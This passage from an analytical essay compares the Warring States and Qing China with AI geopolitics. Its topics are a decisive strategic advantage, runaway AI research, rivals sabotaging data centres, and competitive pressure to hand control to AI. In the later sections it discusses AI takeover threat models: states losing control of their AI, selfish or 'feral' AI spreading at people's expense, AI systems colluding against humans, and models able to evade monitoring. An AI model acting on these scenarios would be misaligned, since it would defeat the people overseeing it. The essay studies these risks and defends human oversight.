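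These threats did not put the same pressure on rulers as the Warring States had. *War and Demand for Technology* (Chen, Hu and Lin, 2026) finds that more unified periods since 770 BC had fewer external wars and fewer military inventions per 10 million people. Population growth could explain part of the lower invention rate, since doubling the population halves the rate if the number of inventions stays the same. But internal conflicts were also associated with fewer military inventions, which suggests that rebellions did not spur invention as foreign rivals did.

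The Qing dynasty is a clearer before-and-after case. From the 1670s to the 1750s it fought the Zunghars, a Mongol people whose empire covered much of Central Asia. Hui follows the historian Peter Perdue, who argues that the contest led both sides to build up their states. The Qing reorganised their supply system and used cannon made by Jesuit missionaries, while the Zunghars built fortified cities and loaded small cannon on camels. The Qing destroyed the Zunghars in 1755–57 and agreed a fixed border with Russia. When a British embassy brought samples of British goods in 1793, the emperor showed little interest. Perdue thinks the Qing might have bought the latest European weapons if the Zunghars had still been a threat.

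That is a conjecture, and the Qing's small tax income might have held them back anyway. But they had defeated the Zunghars, so low taxes do not mean that a state was weak in every respect. They then dominated Asia for about eighty years with little pressure to improve their army, while European states kept competing with one another. Britain defeated them in the First Opium War of 1839–42.

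## Whether AI could let one state dominate the rest

The Qing had no strong rival left in Asia, but then faced Britain, which came from outside the region. Today every state belongs to one worldwide system, so a state that dominated all of it would have no outsiders to fear. Some writers on AI think the technology could give one state that much power. Others expect its rivals to copy the technology, sabotage it or rely on their nuclear weapons.

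Such a lead is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines it as a position in which a state can get the outcomes it wants through every kind of power, and can keep that position indefinitely. Its permanence distinguishes it from the hegemony of Wei or Qi, which other states eventually ended. A state with this advantage could annex its rivals and create a universal empire, or it could leave them formally independent and overrule them whenever it wished.

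### The Warring States analogy

No study seems to have applied Victoria Hui's mechanisms to AI, so the comparison has to combine two largely separate literatures. The closest thing to a link between them is *Welcome To The New Warring States*, a 2025 essay in Noema magazine by Hui Huang, an independent scholar in Shanghai.

Huang compares the United Nations to the late Zhou kings, who had no army but still received deference. Huang argues that as such institutions lose influence, large states behave more like Qin, and the United States and China each accuse the other of being Qin. In this analogy, AI corresponds to iron, which Huang says "propelled Qin to power". If one country's AI were a generation ahead, the gap might resemble the one between American and Iraqi forces in the 1991 Gulf War.

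The analogy fits the Chinese record only in part. Huang also describes iron tools and weapons spreading to all the states, so iron cannot explain why Qin won. Huang suggests that when one system pulls far ahead, other countries may adopt it instead of resisting, and sees this as the logic behind Qin's triumph. But Qin imposed its system on its rivals after conquering them. Huang is closer to Victoria Hui in expecting the most adaptable government to win, rather than the one with the most money or chips.

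### Could the leader outgrow everyone else?

Qin's reforms got more soldiers and taxes out of a given population. AI could make a state's power depend less on the size of its population. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a large group of capable AI agents would rival a skilled workforce, so a country could add to its workforce by buying chips to run more agents. It suggests that access to advanced AI chips may come to define a nation's power, as wealth and population did in the past.

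On that measure the United States is already far ahead. An essay in Foreign Affairs estimates that US firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 percent. No coalition could match that share, but computing power is not the same as military strength. Data centres cannot hold territory, and the US government does not own these firms. Many of the most advanced chips also come from Taiwan, where a war could cut off the supply.

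A leading state might extend its lead much faster if AI took over AI research. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. They calculate that even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would fit into one year. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose supporters expect that once AI does the research, any lead will keep growing until nobody can catch up.

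Whether a lead grows depends on how AI's capability affects the speed of further progress. Suppose the leader starts with a capability of 1.1 and the follower with 1, and both improve by the same rule. The table shows the leader's capability when the follower reaches 10.

| Speed of improvement | Leader's capability | Leader compared with follower |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10.1 | 1.01 times |
| Proportional to capability | 11 | 1.1 times |
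| Proportional to the square of capability | 110 | 11 times |

Only the last rule turns a small lead into an overwhelming one. Under every rule, though, the follower stays behind by the same amount of time, because it follows the same path a little later.

The best evidence against a runaway lead comes from *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026), which reports that Chinese laboratories tend to trail American ones by only months, at a fraction of the cost, and concludes that neither country is likely to gain lasting dominance. That conclusion is sensible given progress so far, but if research became ten times as fast, a rival six months behind would lack five years of progress at the earlier pace. The comparison also depends on models that outsiders can test, and a laboratory may keep a stronger one to itself.

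Drexel adds that even many optimistic researchers increasingly doubt that AI will improve itself so explosively. This is weaker evidence, as he names none of them, and opinion has also moved the other way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that the estimated date when AI will match people at most cognitive tasks has quickly moved closer. They think the early stages of self-accelerating research are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents do so much of the engineering.

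Physical limits could still slow the process. New designs have to pass through procurement and production, and data centres need electricity. Supporters of the dominance doctrine reply that AI could ease these limits, for instance by designing better chips. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) maps such feedbacks between AI and national power, including the costs in electricity, water, land and money. But its model is qualitative, so it can't show which effects are stronger.

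According to Amadori et al., the AI company Anthropic gave investors a version of the doctrine with a date, saying that the companies with the best models of 2025–26 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. Chinese laboratories were still only months behind when Drexel wrote in June 2026. The leaders did not yet have the lead Anthropic had predicted, but it was too early to call the prediction false.

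### The cost of control from a distance

Huang thinks AI could remove much of the rising cost of expansion, because a state could dominate others by building its systems into their ports, hospitals and government offices. Huang's examples are LOGINK, a Chinese platform that collects ship and cargo data from many ports, and the data platform that the American company Palantir has a contract to provide for England's National Health Service.

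Without posting soldiers abroad, a foreign supplier of this kind could watch what happens and might threaten to withdraw the service. When Qin took over Qianling, by contrast, it needed officials there to register households. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian government impossible to remove, and a conqueror could presumably use the same tools on a hostile foreign population.

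But a country can often replace a system it depends on, if it is willing to pay. The US government has already banned some uses of LOGINK. The leverage that embedded systems give their owner is therefore most useful in a short dispute, and it weakens as the other side builds an alternative.

AI also adds costs. The historian Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, compared the United States and China to empires in Foreign Affairs in October 2026. Their article appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026) ("Google's Former CEO and Stanford Scholars Write Together"). They argue that empires more often exhaust themselves than fall to a challenger. They say America has the best chips and models but an ageing electricity grid, while China has plenty of electricity and factories but lacks the most advanced chips. They also doubt that a great power can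 afford technological leadership, worldwide commitments and generous welfare at once. In 2024 the US government spent about $881 billion on interest, slightly more than the $874 billion on defence.

This is the old argument about rising costs, applied to data centres instead of garrisons. It is convincing if AI brings ordinary economic growth. But if automated labour made the economy grow several times faster, the debts would soon be small relative to the economy. A runaway lead also depends on how much AI speeds up growth, so debt would restrain the leading state least when the other states most needed it to.

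### Why weaker states might side with the leader

Most countries cannot build the best models themselves. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) warns that competition between the United States and China could leave these countries behind. Such a country has an obvious reason to bandwagon, because friendly relations with a leader could bring it chips and models, and its resistance would hardly slow the leader. If many countries do this, their payments help the leader build its next system.

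A state that leads in AI could also offer other countries access one at a time, much as Qin offered peace or land to one king at a time. It might not need to bargain. Ferguson and his co-authors argue that other states become dependent simply by using American or Chinese AI. Companies have some of this power too. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that they could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models.

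For now, however, the United States and China are both possible suppliers, and a government that can choose between their systems can bargain as Qin did when it was the weaker third state and Jin and Chu both had to court it. According to Drexel, China has a price advantage in poorer countries, and its cheap, freely available models are gaining users abroad. Bandwagoning is therefore more likely to produce two camps than one empire, at least while the gap between the two leaders stays small.

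### How rivals could keep up

Qin's rivals failed to copy its later strength partly because they had already lost so many wars. Today's China has not been weakened in this way, so the question is how easily it and others can reproduce an AI breakthrough. According to Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), some people expect rivals to imitate quickly, while others think catching up will become slower and more expensive.

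Espionage is the most direct way for a rival to catch up. A trained model is stored in computer files as a set of numbers (its "weights"), so a spy who copies the files gets the result of the training without paying for it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in great secrecy, leaked key information to the Soviet Union. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Stricter security might protect the files, but it could also deter talented researchers and concentrate the work in a few places that an enemy could attack.

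Other states can also get a model without spying if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. A third route is distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A company can block customers it suspects of doing this, but any useful answers it sells could also help train other models. To stop distillation completely, a state would have to keep its best models private and give up the income and influence it gets from selling them.

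These routes spread the quality of a model more easily than the quantity of work it can do. If American and Chinese companies had equally good models, the Foreign Affairs estimate implies that the Americans could still run about seven times as many copies. Chip exports therefore matter a great deal, but US policy on them has been inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues noted in October 2026 that Washington had repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by letting the chipmaker Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They also expect better algorithms to make advanced AI possible on widely available hardware in the long run.

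Katzke and Futerman think a lasting military advantage would require a sudden leap in AI. If AI improved gradually, rivals would see the danger early and have time to copy the technology or interfere. That seems broadly right, but Qin's rivals also had plenty of time to react and failed to use it.

### Could nuclear weapons still deter the leader?

A state that Qin was about to conquer had no way to destroy Qin's capital in return, but a nuclear power could destroy an attacker's capital. A state that leads in AI would therefore have to remove that threat before it could dictate terms to a nuclear rival. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest it might try to use AI to find mobile missile launchers on land, or to make the oceans "transparent" by locating submarines. AI could also help it build a missile defence that nothing gets through.

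A surprise attack on a nuclear-armed state would have to work almost perfectly. If a country has 200 warheads and the attack destroys 95 percent of them, ten remain. If the attacker's defences then stop each of those with a probability of 90 percent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one gets through. If the country had started with 400 warheads, the chance would be 88 percent. To reduce the risk to about 2 percent, the attacker would have to destroy 99 percent of the original 200 and stop each survivor with a probability of 99 percent. It would also have to trust those numbers without having tested the whole plan in a war.

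In a 2025 chapter that Rendall and colleagues discuss, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces, and that even superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Some analysts add that AI could make nuclear weapons easier to protect. Patell and Guest think it is unclear whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, because many difficult technical conditions would have to hold at once.

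Rendall and colleagues are less reassured. They suggest that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. A threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives no reason to expect that disarmament would work. The warning also applies to the attacker's leaders, who would have to risk their own cities on a plan they might not understand.

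Nuclear weapons protect against conquest better than against lesser forms of domination. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "subnuclear dominance" for a lead that lets a state subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, perhaps through cyberweapons or better drones. Few governments would start a nuclear war over a lost market or a disabled port, and most states have no nuclear weapons. So the leading state could plausibly achieve hegemony over much of the world even if it couldn't build a universal empire.

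### Sabotage as a deterrent

Rivals might stop a state before it could use AI to dominate them. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to an AI monopoly, its rivals would disable the project. Because every state would expect this, none would attempt a monopoly.

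The rivals would first spy to find out what to attack. They could then secretly tamper with training data or weights, much as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear programme. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence is impractical, because burying a large data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders or hackers could still get in. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend making each step of escalation clear in advance, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

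MAIM would reduce the kind of free-riding that weakened many *hezong* alliances, because one capable state can sabotage a data centre on its own. With only two leading powers, the one behind also has no other state to wait for.

Sabotage might not work, and states might not dare to try it. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's AI programme. Bombing might, but they find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Timing an attack is also difficult because, unlike with an unmistakable nuclear launch, nobody knows which training run would produce a dangerous lead. A state could therefore start a war over nothing, or wait so long that its rival's system may be able to defend itself.

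The proposal also has a weakness that Hui's theory makes easy to see. The strongest state could use the same methods to quietly damage its rivals' projects and widen its own lead, and AI that is good at hacking would help it do so. Sabotage keeps the peace only if the weaker side can do at least as much damage as the stronger side can.

### Preventive attack and reassurance

Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for any country that races to build superintelligence because it believes this would bring a decisive military advantage. If rivals can steal the technology, they will keep up and the race gains nothing. If they can't, they have a strong reason to attack before the project is finished. The country could escape this dilemma in only three cases. Its rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then it has no reason to race. They might not know how far the project has come, but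 that would be hard to hide because a project of that size uses so much energy and equipment. Or they might think they could win themselves, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

The United States seriously considered a similar attack in the early 1960s, to cripple China's nuclear programme, but never carried it out. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about advanced AI in which the states that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about real governments, because players in a war game know that nobody will die. Rendall and colleagues also see reason to doubt that states would attack, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is close. But they think a government might accept some risk of nuclear war, as President Kennedy's did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see a rival's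 AI rapidly improving itself.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both powers should prefer restraint. They model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these values, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

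The result depends heavily on the value assigned to winning alone, which is only 2 here because it includes the dangers of war, loss of control and tyranny at home. If it were 9, a state would need to be more than 50 percent confident in its rival's restraint for restraint to be the better choice. Above 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a Prisoners' Dilemma. So the two sides of this debate disagree mainly about how dangerous victory would be.

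Restraint would be easier if the leading state could promise not to destroy its rivals, but Patell and Guest explain why such a promise is hard to believe. Penalties that matter to the state today may matter little once it has outgrown everyone else, and its leaders or their aims may change once it has that power. Sacrifices meant to show peaceful intent do not help much either, because an aggressive state has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack and would willingly make the same sacrifices.

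They find more promise in measures that change what the leading state can gain. It could place valuable assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word. More ambitiously, it could build AI that refuses to help attack other countries. But developers cannot yet make such refusals reliable, and rivals would also need proof that the state had no secret AI that would help with an attack.

The leader may not have to reassure its rivals completely, however. A rival will be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the leader will get it and whether the leader would use it. If the rival put these chances at 40, 50 and 20 percent, it would see a 4 percent chance of the leader gaining and using such an advantage. Halving the last figure would lower this to 2 percent, which might be enough to make war look like the worse option.

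It is also uncertain how many states seek domination. The Trump administration says that it wants "global AI dominance", but Rendall and colleagues find that China does not, at least in public, talk or act as if it were racing for superintelligence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend not to regard AI competition as a whole as an arms race, because AI has many civilian uses. Liu and Widder also question how real the race is in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (2026). When they wrote, in mid-November 2026, the American and Chinese presidents were about to continue their talks on AI at a summit in Shenzhen.

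### How an AI leader's position would differ from Qin's

Apart from nuclear weapons, the clearest difference from Qin is that private companies build and own the leading American models, whereas Qin's counties and soldiers belonged to its ruler. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes OpenAI researchers who think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country. In Hui's terms, a government that rents its most important capability from a company looks more like a French king who hired a military contractor than like Qin.

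The government could change this by buying more from the companies or controlling them more closely. It has already offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military contracts worth up to $200 million. Foreign governments may not distinguish between the companies and the state anyway. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as a sign of American state power. Katzke and Futerman also warn that the few people in control of a superintelligent system would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, which would make a coup much easier.

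An AI leader might also have only one serious rival, whereas Qin had six large ones. Waltz considered systems with two great powers more stable than those with several, because each power watches the other closely and cannot rely on someone else to contain it. But a system with several powers can more easily replace one that declines. When Wei declined, Qi was strong enough to take its place as the main obstacle to Qin, and it is not obvious which country could do the same if China or the United States fell far behind.

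Qin also needed 135 years to get from its first major reforms to its final conquest. If AI research accelerated sharply, a lead might become decisive within a year or two, too quickly for an alliance to form. Other states might not know that they were losing, because AI capability is much harder to measure than the number of missiles or soldiers. The leader would also have to turn software into weapons, factories and political control before its rivals caught up or attacked.

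Unlike Qin's registers and laws, an AI system might act on its own. Rendall and colleagues write that a decisive advantage could take the world "from anarchy to hierarchy", with one state above all the others. If that state lost control of its AI, the AI might end up at the top instead. Katzke and Futerman argue that the rapid progress a state would need to overtake all the others also makes losing control more likely, because its engineers would have very little time to develop new methods of control.

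## Whether dominance would end the pressure to hand control to AI

A state that dominated all its rivals would no longer have to keep up with anyone. This matters for a well-known argument that competition will make people hand control to AI, even if no AI system ever attacks them. According to the argument, states that let AI make more of their decisions will outperform states that keep humans in charge, so cautious states must copy them or lose. Eventually, humans will decide very little in any state. The argument assumes that the rivalry never ends, but the rivalry among the Warring States ended with a single winner.

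### How competition could favour delegation

Hendrycks (2023) makes an early version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which can apply to nonliving things. Individuals must differ, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some versions must spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI will meet all three because developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever works.

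Hendrycks expects people to give up control in small steps. A company first checks its AI's work carefully. After months without a mistake, the checks look wasteful, so it drops them. Later it gives the AI open-ended tasks, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. He thinks companies and countries that refuse to give up control will lose to those that give it up. He also expects the AI systems that spread most to be selfish, meaning that they spread at people's expense, intentionally or not.

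*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming selfish AI. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. Once AI does that work better, this reason disappears, and those who resist replacing people eventually lose their place to those who do not.

Selection in favor of states that delegate heavily to AI takes time. Suppose these states start with 10 percent of the world's power, and the ratio of their power to that of the cautious states grows by 10 percent a year. They would hold 22 percent after ten years, half after about 23 years and more than 90 percent after 48. The shift would be faster if cautious states imitated them, but a short contest could end before much power had changed hands.

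Hendrycks's historical evidence comes from AI development. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed rules that its engineers could inspect. Later systems learned on their own and became better but harder to understand, so developers gave up transparency for performance. The argument about states requires that a state lose power by keeping humans in charge, which does not follow from this history.

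In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions without evolving as wild animals do. Engineers choose which systems to copy and can foresee some effects of their changes, so the process is more like breeding livestock, and breeders can select for obedience. They agree that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision. Their argument is a good answer to Hendrycks's claim about selfishness, but it does little to answer Kulveit and colleagues, because an obedient AI can also replace an official, and probably would sooner than a disobedient one.

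In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. He argues that people respond to what they expect from AI, much as bank customers who fear a collapse can cause one by withdrawing their money. People may therefore organise against AI before it can replace them.

Jedlička is probably right that countries are unlikely to hand control to AI without serious opposition. But if the public in one country blocks delegation and a rival goes ahead, the first country is still at a competitive disadvantage. To prevent this, resistance would have to succeed in all the leading states or lead to an agreement between them.

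### Why the pressure could peak before it ends

If one state eventually wins, the pressure from foreign rivals is temporary, but it may be strongest just before that state wins. Hendrycks imagines wartime leaders who see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their AI weapons if they give the weapons more autonomy. In his example, they are certain to lose the war if they refuse while the enemy goes ahead.

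Suppose giving AI more autonomy would prevent an otherwise certain defeat but carry a 10 percent chance of losing control. If leaders consider losing control *k* times as bad as losing the war, the expected harm is 0.1*k* from delegating and 1 from refusing, so they delegate if *k* is below 10. If refusing brought only a 20 percent chance of defeat, they would delegate only if *k* were below 2. Leaders who refused to delegate while they felt secure could therefore agree once they became desperate.

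Rendall and colleagues suggest that automating nuclear launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Zhao's king took a comparable gamble at Changping when he replaced a defensive general with one who attacked, after several defeats.

The winner might be the state that had delegated the most to AI. This is most likely if the contest is close and delegation brings a large advantage. A state far ahead could keep human checks that slowed it down and still win, and a state that delegated recklessly might be ruined by its AI's mistakes.

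After winning, a government could put people back in charge without falling behind a rival, but it might not want to. The Han dynasty kept Qin's household registers and counties long after the wars that had encouraged them. Kulveit and colleagues also give reasons for automating a government that are unrelated to foreign rivals. AI administrators may be cheaper and more consistent than human ones. If a ruler can control them, they also won't build their own power bases or refuse orders on principle. A ruler whose only remaining enemies were at home might value this even more than a ruler at war would.

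Hendrycks also warns that the winning government might already have lost control to its AI. According to Amadori and colleagues, the belief that people could keep control of superintelligence is central to the dominance doctrine. If that belief is wrong, no human government would be able to reconsider.

### Three possible outcomes

| Outcome | Who could restore human oversight | Why they might | What could prevent it |
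|---|---|---|---|
| Several powers keep competing | Each government, in its own country | Accidents, public pressure or fear of a coup | The cost of falling behind |
| One power dominates | Its leaders, or people inside it who can put pressure on them | Fear of their own AI, or dependence on people | No outsider can force them, and they may need nobody inside |
| Rivals enforce agreed limits | Governments and companies acting together | A shared fear of losing control | Cheating and poor measurement |

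When several powers compete, how much one loses by restoring human oversight depends on what the others do. If all the major powers kept humans in charge of the same decisions, none would lose ground to another by doing so. Two powers might keep human officials out of habit or caution, much as France and the Habsburgs both kept their mercenaries, but only until one of them saw a large enough gain from changing.

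Rivalry also gives some protection against bad government. Bostrom (2005) points out in *What is a Singleton?* that other states may overtake or invade a badly run state, its people may leave, and its reformers can copy more successful societies.

### If rulers no longer need people

Hui's account of bargaining suggests another benefit of rivalry, since Warring States rulers made concessions to people whose work and military service they needed. Citing Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that modern states had a reason to provide schools and extend political rights when they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers.

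AI could remove that benefit while the rivalry continued. A government that gets 90 percent of its revenue from people's work loses 9 percent of its revenue if a tenth of them leave or stop paying. If AI came to produce 90 percent of the revenue instead, the government would lose only 1 percent when a tenth of the people did the same. Automated soldiers and police would also make it less afraid of mutiny or revolt.

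If AI replaces soldiers, officials and taxpayers before any state wins, people will lose their bargaining power without a conquest. Continued rivalry could then hurt them, because any money a government spent on people it did not need would be unavailable for the contest. In Hui's account, Chinese rulers withdrew their concessions after unification. With AI, rulers could do this much earlier, and a later conquest might mainly remove people's hope of help or refuge abroad.

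The strongest reply is that people can bargain before they lose their leverage. Governments will still need workers and soldiers during the transition, and these groups could demand legal rights or a share of AI profits while a strike would still hurt. The institutions they win might last even after governments no longer need them to work or fight. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one.

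This reply is a good reason to act early, but Norway still depends on human workers, soldiers and officials, so we cannot infer from its example what would happen if a government needed none of them. Someone must also be able to enforce the guarantees later. An army of machines that obeys whoever holds office would offer no protection against an officeholder who ignored the law. People would probably need AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, and a way to check that the government had not altered them.

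### Competition inside a dominant power

Bostrom calls a world order with a single top-level decision-maker a "singleton". It must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and to control major matters such as taxation and territory. A universal empire may not meet these conditions. Qin did not, since rebels overthrew it after fifteen years. A singleton could also be a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another and enforce it.

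Bostrom thinks the main advantage of a singleton is that it could solve coordination problems that independent states might never solve. It could end arms races and change which traits competition rewards, for example by refusing contracts to any company that removed human checks. But a bad singleton would have no neighbours to surpass it or take in its people, and with enough surveillance it might last forever. Human oversight everywhere would then depend on whoever controlled the singleton.

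One objection is that factions, companies and AI systems would keep competing inside the dominant power. *The Future of Darwinism* points out that internal conflicts drive a state's policies, whereas the cells of a body carry out instructions in their shared DNA. Hendrycks gives a small example from 2010, when the US Department of Agriculture urged Americans to eat more cheese while the Food and Drug Administration urged them to eat less saturated fat. In a dominant power, ministers might rely on AI to outmanoeuvre one another, and companies would still save money by replacing workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from automation to use their wealth to influence the government, which could weaken any rules protecting human control.

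The objection is right that selection would continue, but a government can set the terms of competition under its authority. If it requires human approval for certain decisions, all its companies face the same burden, and it can close any company that breaks the rule. It has no such power over a sovereign rival. Chinese history also gives some reason to think that internal conflict drives military innovation less than foreign competition does, since rebellions were associated with fewer military inventions. Dominance would therefore probably reduce the pressure to delegate to AI if the dominant state's leaders wanted human oversight. If they did not, internal competition would give them little reason to change their minds.

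There might also be too little internal conflict. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers software that imitates individual human brains closely enough to do their work. Such software would be easy to copy, and Shulman argues that selection could favour groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. These groups might solve global coordination problems, but they might also override human values. If copies of one AI model behaved similarly, a government staffed by them might have few factions and nobody inside it who would side with the public.

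Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", a group of AI systems and people that would band together against any AI seeking too much power. He says it could work only while no single member was stronger than all the others combined. That condition no longer held for Qin's rivals once Qin had outgrown them. Hendrycks also warns that the AI systems might collude against the humans.

The leaders of a dominant power might still restore human oversight because they feared their own AI. Amadori and colleagues are unsure whether a state that won an AI race could remain stable internally. Unrest might force its leaders to make concessions, but only if they still needed people to restore order. Otherwise they could respond by automating more of the police.

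### Limits that rivals could enforce

An agreement between rivals could remove some of the pressure to delegate to AI without putting one state in charge. Governments and companies could then restore oversight together without losing ground to one another. All of them would fear losing control, but a state that was behind would have an extra reason to favour limits, and the leader would have an extra reason to resist them.

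Hendrycks thinks that unprecedented cooperation could stop natural selection from shaping AI, and takes some encouragement from treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful and expect most limits on AI's influence to be stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more people gain by evading it. If only some countries adopt such limits, the countries where people have the least power may end up with the strongest economies.

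Cheating would be especially tempting if it could bring lasting dominance. Suppose a state gains 10 by cheating undetected and loses 30 if the others catch it. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection passes 25 percent. If the prospect of dominance raises the gain to 300, cheating remains worthwhile until the chance of detection reaches about 91 percent.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on these limits. They also want safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

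Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing a limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely next words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so each company would promise not to go below a certain level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing OpenAI's figures helps competitors see where it stands, but Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures was more important.

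Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published his company's own curve and offered to collaborate, but described three drawbacks of using pretraining loss, which is perplexity on a logarithmic scale. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic Responds to the Idea of an AI Speed Limit") reports the figures he used to illustrate this:

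| OpenAI models compared | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also thinks companies could make their loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit might also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. He would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

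Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity alone. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as that of the best such models overall (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). At that rate, two years under the limit would still bring about one year of normal progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models, especially if a limit made those companies concentrate on other ways to improve them.

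OpenAI and Anthropic cannot commit the American or Chinese government to any of this. A limit on capability also would not stop a government from giving a permitted model control of its weapons or tax offices. To keep people in charge, rival states would have to agree on which decisions humans must make and let inspectors check that humans were really making them.
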